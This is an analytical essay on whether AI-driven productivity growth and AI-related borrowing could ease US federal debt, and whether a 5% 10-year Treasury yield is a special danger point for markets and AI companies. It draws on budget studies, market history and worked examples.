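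Congress may not allow that. Dynan and colleagues point out that revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programs, have stayed roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades. If Congress kept all non-interest spending at its old share of GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain. AI growth would then make the country richer but leave the debt problem largely unchanged.

In this study, interest rates affect the debt ratio less than spending does. The CBO assumes that rates rise by about as much as productivity growth. If they didn't rise at all, the debt ratio would fall by another 12 points. Dynan and colleagues note that an AI boom could raise or lower rates.

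The distribution of the gains affects the budget too, and economists disagree on the direction. The Budget Lab at Yale finds that debt would level off relative to GDP if AI raised productivity without mass unemployment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). But AI may shift income from workers to the owners of machines and software. The top federal tax rate is 37% on wages and 21% on corporate profits, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) explains. In a less favorable case, Yale's estimate of the revenue gain by 2030 is roughly half as large, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?*

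Dynan and colleagues get the opposite result when all of the gains go to the richest fifth of households. Debt then falls by 49 points instead of 39, because those households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. The two findings are compatible because Dynan and colleagues kept the split between wages and profits the same, so much of the new income in this scenario is high salaries, which the government taxes heavily. If that income went to shareholders instead, they could put off tax on their gains for years by not selling their shares.

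*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) considers a much bigger shock, a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity that would cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. The paper then adds effects particular to AI: people may live longer and collect more benefits, displaced workers may need support, and an arms race may raise defense spending. Together with higher interest rates and lower taxes on capital, these effects could offset more than half of the improvement, leaving the deficit above 4% of GDP.

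An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that faster productivity growth would make the deficit 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%, by raising health care prices and real interest rates. The debt ratio could still be lower, because with debt at 100% of GDP, one extra point of growth takes almost a point a year off the ratio, more than the 0.7 points the larger deficit would add.

For now, the boom may even reduce tax revenue, because companies can deduct the cost of AI investments from their taxable income, as the think tank Third Way notes. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and deducts the whole cost at once, it pays $12.6 billion less tax that year at a 21% rate. Its later deductions are smaller, so the government eventually gets much of that money back. But while investment keeps growing, companies keep claiming new deductions, which hold down revenue.

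### The Economist's warning about a dangerous bet

In August 2026 The Economist argued that governments are making a dangerous bet on AI-driven growth. Lustig, Kung and Paron see investors in Treasuries as similarly dependent on it, and call Treasuries a "massive bet on AI" in their work on AI model releases.

The warning seems right about the imbalance of risks. The government has already borrowed the money and will owe it whether or not AI succeeds. Half a percentage point of extra productivity growth would be a large success, but it would offset only about half of the increase in debt that the CBO expects by 2056. If interest rates were one percentage point higher without extra growth, that would add 47 points to the debt ratio, more than the 39 points that Dynan and colleagues expect the productivity gain to remove.

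"Bet" may suggest more planning than there has been, since Congress would probably run large deficits even without AI. But the deficits make the bet harder to win. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in the podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* that government borrowing raises interest rates for the private sector and so hurts AI development. On this view, Bessent has the problem backward when he asks technology companies to borrow for shorter periods. Mallaby and his co-host, Rebecca Patterson, agree that AI debt raises Treasury yields somewhat, but they think the investment is good for the economy and blame deficits for most of the rise in yields.

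### If the boom ends badly

Almost 40% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey, which Patterson cites, thought hyperscaler spending was the most likely source of a panic in the debt market. Such a panic would affect the federal budget mainly through taxes and growth. If share prices fell, investors would pay less capital gains tax, technology workers would pay less income tax on the shares they receive as pay, and wealthy households would spend less. Companies would cancel data centers, so builders and equipment makers would lose orders, and laid-off workers would claim benefits.

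The end of the dot-com boom gives an idea of the scale. Federal income tax receipts from individuals fell from about $1 trillion in fiscal 2000 to about $790 billion in 2003, and a budget surplus of $236 billion became a deficit of $378 billion. Tax cuts and new military spending, rather than the crash, account for a good part of that.

Suppose an AI crash cuts nominal growth from 3.8% to 1% for a year and raises the primary deficit from 3% to 5% of GDP. Debt that starts at 100% of GDP then rises to 107.8% instead of 103%. In that first year, the lost growth and tax revenue affect the debt ratio far more than refinancing does, even though the government has to refinance trillions of dollars. If yields are one point higher than before, the average interest rate on the debt rises by about 0.3 points and the ratio reaches 108.1%. If frightened investors buy Treasuries and yields are one point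 lower, it reaches 107.5%.

Lower yields would help more if they lasted. The 10-year yield averaged about 6% in 2000 and 4% in 2003, and a similar fall now would gradually reduce the government's interest bill on a debt much larger than it was then. But if yields were one percentage point lower, the savings would take most of a decade to make up for that single bad year.

Investors may not rush into Treasuries this time. After the tariff announcements of April 2025, share prices fell and the 10-year yield rose by about half a point within a week. In 2000, government debt was only about a third of GDP and the budget was in surplus. The Federal Reserve could also cut its rate quickly after the crash because inflation was low. With inflation now at 3.7%, it might wait. An AI crash would probably lower inflation by reducing demand, but if oil kept prices rising, the government could face falling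 tax revenue and high interest rates at the same time.

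## Whether 5% is a danger line

In late September 2026, an opinion column from the Indian broadcaster NDTV called a 10-year Treasury yield of 5% a danger line. Similar language was already common. The World Socialist Web Site published *US Treasury bond yield hits a “line in the sand”* (2026) the day after the yield first touched 5%. On 23 September, the Thai columnist มานะสันต์ (2026) wrote in *เส้นตายที่ถูกข้าม เมื่อพันธบัตรกลายเป็นเขตอันตราย* that bonds had become a danger zone now that the yield had crossed 5%.

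If crossing 5% does extra damage, a small rise caused by AI borrowing matters much more than its size suggests. The yield reached a high of 5.01% on 14 September. ING's estimate implies that AI borrowing added about 5 basis points, so without it the high that day would have been about 4.96%. If 5% is not a special threshold, those 5 basis points did about as much harm as any other rise of the same size.

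### What Sharma and Yardeni mean by 5%

Ruchir Sharma, chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, made the most detailed case that 5% is a danger line. He argued in a Financial Times column, *Why America's debt binge is starting to matter* (Sharma, 2026), that a decisive break above 5% could derail the AI boom. The yield was about 4.8% when the column appeared in early September.

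Sharma finds that every big financial bubble of the past 300 years burst only after companies' borrowing costs had risen sharply. Usually the companies cause the rise themselves by borrowing heavily to invest, which overheats the economy and pushes up interest rates. Sharma thinks the current boom is different because most of the excess borrowing is the government's. The federal deficit has run at about 6% of GDP this decade, more than twice the average of earlier decades. The big technology companies only began to pile up debt in the past year and can still manage it.

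In this account, the government crowds out the AI companies. Sharma estimates this year's revenue from the use of AI at about $200 billion, compared with more than $1 trillion of spending on data centers and other infrastructure. Companies increasingly sell bonds and shares to cover the gap. Sharma expects many technology companies to be shut out of the bond market once investors can get more than 5% from the government, or more than 2.5% after expected inflation.

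It is harder to say why this should happen at 5% rather than at 4.7% or 5.6%. One reason, according to *美债才是AI泡沫的“终极杀手”？*, 张's Chinese summary of the column, is that 5% has been the top of the yield's range since the dot-com era. Sharma also argues that a yield settled above 5% would soon push the interest rate on the government's debt above the economy's expected growth rate, the point at which debt becomes much harder to stabilize. But that comparison puts the dangerous yield at about 6% or 3.8%, depending on which growth rate one uses. The economy grew by about 6% in fiscal 2026 before subtracting inflation, while the government paid an average of 3.53% on its debt, according to *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt* (Ma, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects growth of only about 3.8% in the long run.

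Ed Yardeni considers 4% to 5% the normal range for the 10-year yield, according to the trading platform Webull. As the yield neared the top of that range in August, he began to treat 5% as a test of whether investors still trusted the Trump administration's budget policy. He was watching for "bond vigilantes", investors who sell government bonds until the government changes its policies. Their sales raise the government's interest bill, which eventually forces it to cut the deficit. Yardeni wasn't predicting a crisis, and on this view the yield can cross 5% without causing one.

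### Why the damage grows gradually

Higher yields hurt share prices partly because they reduce what profits far in the future are worth today. An investor who can earn 4% a year needs to put aside $67.56 now to have $100 in ten years. At 5%, the investor needs only $61.39, so the future $100 is worth 9% less today than it is at 4%. The calculation is $100 / (1 + yield)^years.

| Yield | $100 due in 2 years | $100 due in 10 years | $100 due in 30 years |
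|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | $92.46 | $67.56 | $30.83 |
| 4.9% | $90.88 | $61.98 | $23.81 |
| 5.0% | $90.70 | $61.39 | $23.14 |
| 5.1% | $90.53 | $60.81 | $22.49 |
| 6.0% | $89.00 | $55.84 | $17.41 |

Higher yields reduce the present value of the most distant profits the most, which hurts companies that investors value for what AI might earn in the 2040s. A rise from 4.9% to 5.0% lowers the present value of $100 due in ten years by 59 cents, and a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% lowers it by 58 cents, so crossing 5% has no special effect. Share prices may fall less than this, because investors who raise their growth forecasts expect larger profits as well as higher interest rates.

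Higher yields also make safe bonds a better alternative to shares. Sharma notes that a yield above 5% would exceed the earnings yield on US shares, meaning companies' annual profits divided by their share prices, and that this has held back shares in the past. The point where the two yields cross does seem to be a line, but they aren't really comparable, because a company can raise its prices with inflation while a Treasury note pays the same coupon for ten years. With expected inflation of 2.4%, a 5% note earns about 2.6% after inflation, well below an earnings yield of nearly 5%. Treasury yields were also higher than the earnings yield for most of the 1980s and 1990s, when shares did very well.

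Companies also refinance gradually. If rates rise by one percentage point, a company with $10 billion of debt, a fifth of it due each year, pays an extra $20 million in interest in the first year and an extra $100 million only after five years. The extra interest is the same whether rates rose from 4% to 5% or from 4.5% to 5.5%.

### What could make one yield special

*When do bond yields become too high?* (Labia, 2026) gives both economic and psychological reasons for watching 5%. The psychological reasons are more likely to explain a sudden break, because people pay attention to round numbers.

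Some investors have a fixed target return. A life insurer that has promised its customers 4.5% a year can lock in a profit once Treasuries yield 5%, so it may sell shares to buy a lot of bonds. This would lower share prices, but it would also hold down the yield. The Thai column calls 5% a "key resistance", a trader's term for a level where earlier rises have stopped, and the yield did fall back after touching 5% in October 2023. But American public pension funds typically aim for about 7%, so a 5% Treasury yield is still too low for them.

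Forced selling is more dangerous. Suppose a hedge fund puts up $50 million of its own, borrows $950 million and buys $1 billion of 10-year notes without protecting itself against a rise in yields. Each rise of 0.1 percentage points costs it about $7.8 million. If yields rise half a point, it loses $39 million of its $50 million, its lenders want more cash, and it has to sell. If many funds are in this position, their sales raise yields further and force others to sell.

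British pension funds went through something like this in September 2022. Many had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to long-dated government bonds. When the 30-year yield jumped by more than a percentage point in about a week, they had to sell bonds to raise cash, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after selling, at a loss, bonds it had bought when yields were below 2%. The 10-year Treasury yield was only about 4% when the bank failed.

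In both cases the breaking point depended on what investors had paid for their bonds and how much they had borrowed. The hypothetical hedge fund gets into trouble at 5% if it bought at 4.5%, and at 5.3% if it bought at 4.8%. A break at exactly 5% would require many investors to have bought at similar yields with similar amounts of borrowed money, or to have planned to sell at 5%.

Investors might sell shares when the yield passes 5% because they expect everyone else to. Each then has a reason to sell first, and shares fall. Columns about danger lines can make this more likely by giving everyone the same number. But investors who see the yield approaching 5% will sell before it gets there. The yield was 4.8% in early September, so anyone convinced by Sharma had days to sell beforehand, which would spread the fall over those days. And if higher yields have done little harm to company profits,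 other investors will buy the shares at the lower price.

Officials can also have a yield level that prompts them to act. In 2025 Joachim Klement, a strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, warned that rising long-term yields were endangering the data center boom. He asked whether the Federal Reserve might rescue AI companies and the government in 2026 by holding those yields down. The Federal Reserve raised its short-term rate instead. The Treasury did step in with larger buybacks in August, but the 10-year yield was still around 4.7% then, and officials were apparently worried about the 30-year yield.

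### The years above 5%

The 10-year yield averaged more than 5% in every year from 1967 to 2001, and peaked near 16% in 1981. Over those 35 years the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose about fourteenfold excluding dividends, while consumer prices rose a little more than fivefold. The period included deep recessions and long stretches when shares did badly, but the economy and the stock market could clearly withstand yields above 5%.

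The dot-com boom is a closer test of Sharma's argument, because it was also an investment boom built on new technology. The yield fell below 5% in late 1998, when a financial scare sent investors into Treasuries, and climbed back above it in February 1999. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite more than doubled over the following year. When it peaked in March 2000, the yield had been above 5% for about a year and had already begun to fall from a high of almost 6.8%. The Federal Reserve had been raising its short-term rate since June 1999, and higher rates may well have helped end the boom, but they didn't end it as soon as the yield passed 5%.

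The table shows what shares did after four of the times the yield reached 5% before 2026:

| When the yield reached 5% | S&P 500 one year later, before dividends |
|---|---|
| February 1999 | Up about 10% |
| April 2006 | Up about 13% |
| June 2007 | Down about 9% |
| October 2023 (briefly, in trading) | Up about 37% |

The table leaves out 2001 and early 2002, when the yield dipped below 5% and rose back above it several times. Shares fell in the year after each of those crossings, but the dot-com crash was already under way. There are too few cases to prove much. The bad outcome in 2007 came with a banking crisis that began in risky home loans. Those borrowers had counted on refinancing and then couldn't, which is relevant to the more indebted AI companies.

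Sharma also stresses speed. A yield above 5% by November would mean a jump of more than 75 basis points in six months, and he says that such jumps have historically ended rising stock markets. The yield certainly rose that fast in 2026. The crash of October 1987 fits this pattern, because the yield had risen by about two percentage points in the previous six months. But in 1994 the yield rose by much more than 75 basis points in six months and shares only stalled. The S&P 500 ended that year down less than 2% and rose by 34% the next.

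### Why 5% may hurt more now

Sharma counters the 1990s comparison by saying that the US government owed much less then. That decade ended with a budget surplus. Debt held by the public has since roughly tripled as a share of GDP, to about 100%.

Ma's argument is strongest on the government's interest costs. He cites a Peter G. Peterson Foundation estimate that net interest reached 3.2% of GDP in fiscal 2026, breaking a record set in 1991. The 10-year yield averaged almost 8% in 1991. The government now pays an average rate of only 3.53% but spends a larger share of GDP on interest because it owes so much more. If it had to refinance all its debt at 5%, interest would eventually take about 5% of GDP.

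Sharma concludes that any increase in the government's borrowing costs will squeeze other borrowers sooner and harder than it would have in the 1990s. "Sooner" is doubtful, because most government debt carries older, lower rates and takes years to come due. Investors may react before then, as they did to debt warnings for much of the summer. Pringle (2026) reported in *As 10-year Treasury yield hits 5%* that budget campaigners were warning of a debt spiral the day after the yield crossed 5%. But a larger debt makes any yield more costly, including 4.5%, so it strengthens the case for worrying about high yields but doesn't explain why 5% should be the danger line.

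Shares are also more expensive than they were for most of the period when yields exceeded 5%. If their earnings yield is below 5%, investors are paying more than 20 times annual profits, compared with about 8 times in 1981. In early September the gap between the 30-year Treasury yield and the dividend yield on shares was the widest since the dot-com crash, according to Société Générale figures in 凤凰网's *美债5%警报拉响* (2026).

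Expensive shares react more than cheap ones to a change in interest rates. A simple formula values a share at next year's payout divided by the return investors require minus the payout's growth rate. With a payout of $1 growing at 4% a year and a required return of 8%, the share is worth $25. If the required return rises to 9%, it is worth $20, a fall of 20%. If the required return starts at 12%, as in a cheap market, the same increase lowers the price from $12.50 to $11.11, a fall of only 11%. But in early 2000 investors were paying considerably more than 20 times profits while Treasury yields were above 6%, and nobody could have predicted the date of the crash from either number.

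### Shares and bonds after the crossing

The yield didn't pause for long at 5%. It reached 5.342% on 1 October, above its 2007 peak, after the largest quarterly rise of the century, according to Reuters' *10 year US Treasury yield hits highest since 2002* (2026). It may have gone slightly higher still, because Once (2026), in *Treasury yields breach 21-year high*, again described it as the highest since 2002 on 7 October. (The headline's "21-year" should be 24.)

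Bond investors had a terrible quarter, and interest rates swung sharply in mid-October. But trading didn't break down as it had in Britain in 2022, and the 10-year yield soon began to ease. The yield may have risen so quickly in September because passing 5% set off some selling, but the Federal Reserve's rate increase two days after the yield first reached 5% could explain the speed just as easily.

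Large technology shares held up surprisingly well. The S&P 500 was at about 7,708 around 29 September, when the yield was 2 basis points from its 2007 peak (Ehsan, *The 10-Year Yield Is 2 Basis Points From Its 2007 Peak*, 2026). By about 7 October it had risen 1.2% to 7,803 (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Reaches a 24-Year High Before a $39B Auction*, 2026). The Nasdaq 100, which includes many AI companies, gained 2.3%. The Russell 2000 index of smaller companies lost 0.9%, which makes sense if higher rates were hurting, since small companies tend to have more floating-rate debt. About a week of share prices is weak evidence, but a collapse in AI shares at 5% would have been visible by then.

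AI shares fell hard in early November, but the yield had been easing for weeks by then. Ma reports that investors were buying Treasuries for safety. That is nearly the opposite of Sharma's account, in which high Treasury yields draw money out of AI. Higher borrowing costs could still have made investors more nervous. In 1999 and 2000 that effect took a year to appear, so two months isn't long enough to rule it out. Hindustan Times' *What happens if the US 10-year Treasury yield hits 5%?* (2026) was more careful than most, warning of pressure on shares if yields stayed high.

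### Households

Mortgage rates rose along with the yield well before it reached 5%. The average 30-year rate went from under 6% at the end of February to 6.65% on 22 May, according to Mortgage News Daily figures in Axios' *The bond market is telling us the free lunch is over* (2026). That was about two percentage points above the 10-year yield. If the gap stayed the same, the mortgage rate would have been around 7.3% when the yield peaked. The monthly payment on a new $300,000 loan would then have been about $2,057, compared with $1,799 at 6%.

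*Treasury yields hit 2002 highs as bond market selloff deepens* (Once, 2026) described mortgage rates in early October as the highest in a generation. That is probably an exaggeration unless the gap between mortgage rates and Treasury yields had widened a lot, because Freddie Mac's weekly survey showed a rate of 7.79% in October 2023. Most Americans with a mortgage have a fixed rate, so higher rates don't affect them until they move house.

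Revell (2026), in *Bond yields are hovering near multi-year highs*, adds credit cards, car loans and student loans to the list of things that become more expensive. But card rates mostly follow the Federal Reserve's short-term rate, and would have risen in September even if the 10-year yield had been 4.9%. The government sets the rate on new federal student loans once a year, using the 10-year note auction in May, so a yield above 5% in the autumn affects those borrowers only if it lasts until the next May auction.

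### Cash-rich and indebted AI companies

One more percentage point of interest is a small cost for the hyperscalers. They had sold about $220 billion of debt by 10 August, and an extra point on all of it would add $2.2 billion a year. That is about 0.2% of the more than $1 trillion that large technology companies plan to invest each year. Even if the industry borrowed the entire $800 billion gap between Sharma's figures for AI spending and AI revenue, an extra point would add $8 billion a year, or 4% of this year's AI revenue. That would be a burden but probably a manageable one, although it would grow with each further year of borrowing. These figures help explain why Treasury Secretary Bessent called the companies "almost yield-agnostic".

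The hyperscalers' bond sales doubled after Klement's warning, which also suggests that high yields alone don't stop them from borrowing. Signs of a slowdown appeared in the autumn of 2026, but PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui attributed it to permit limits and higher costs. Higher interest may be among those costs, but it doesn't look like the main one. None of this means the hyperscalers can't borrow.

A fall in share prices could constrain companies building data centers more than interest does. If Alphabet's shares lose 20% of their value, the company has to sell 25% more of them to raise the same cash. Shareholders who now support spending on data centers might start asking companies to return the cash to them instead.

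Companies that rent out computing power are much less able to absorb higher interest rates. Suppose such a company builds a $10 billion data center with $8 billion of borrowed money and earns $1.1 billion a year from it before interest. At 10% interest, it pays lenders $800 million and keeps $300 million, a 15% return on its own $2 billion. At 11% it keeps $220 million, and at 14% it loses $20 million.

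CoreWeave is the best-known company of this kind, and by mid-October its bonds had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar. A five-year bond with a 9% coupon yields about 15% at that price. The Treasury yield had risen only about one percentage point since February, so it can explain only a small part of the increase. Most of the increase came from lenders demanding extra yield because they doubted that data centers would earn enough. Those doubts would have been almost as damaging with the 10-year Treasury yield at 4.5%.

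The trouble could still spread to stronger companies. The Straits Times reported fears of contagion from Oracle, which is a hyperscaler but has a lot of debt and some delayed projects. The other hyperscalers rent computing power from companies like CoreWeave, so if those companies couldn't refinance, the hyperscalers would have to pay for more of the construction themselves or do without some of the capacity.
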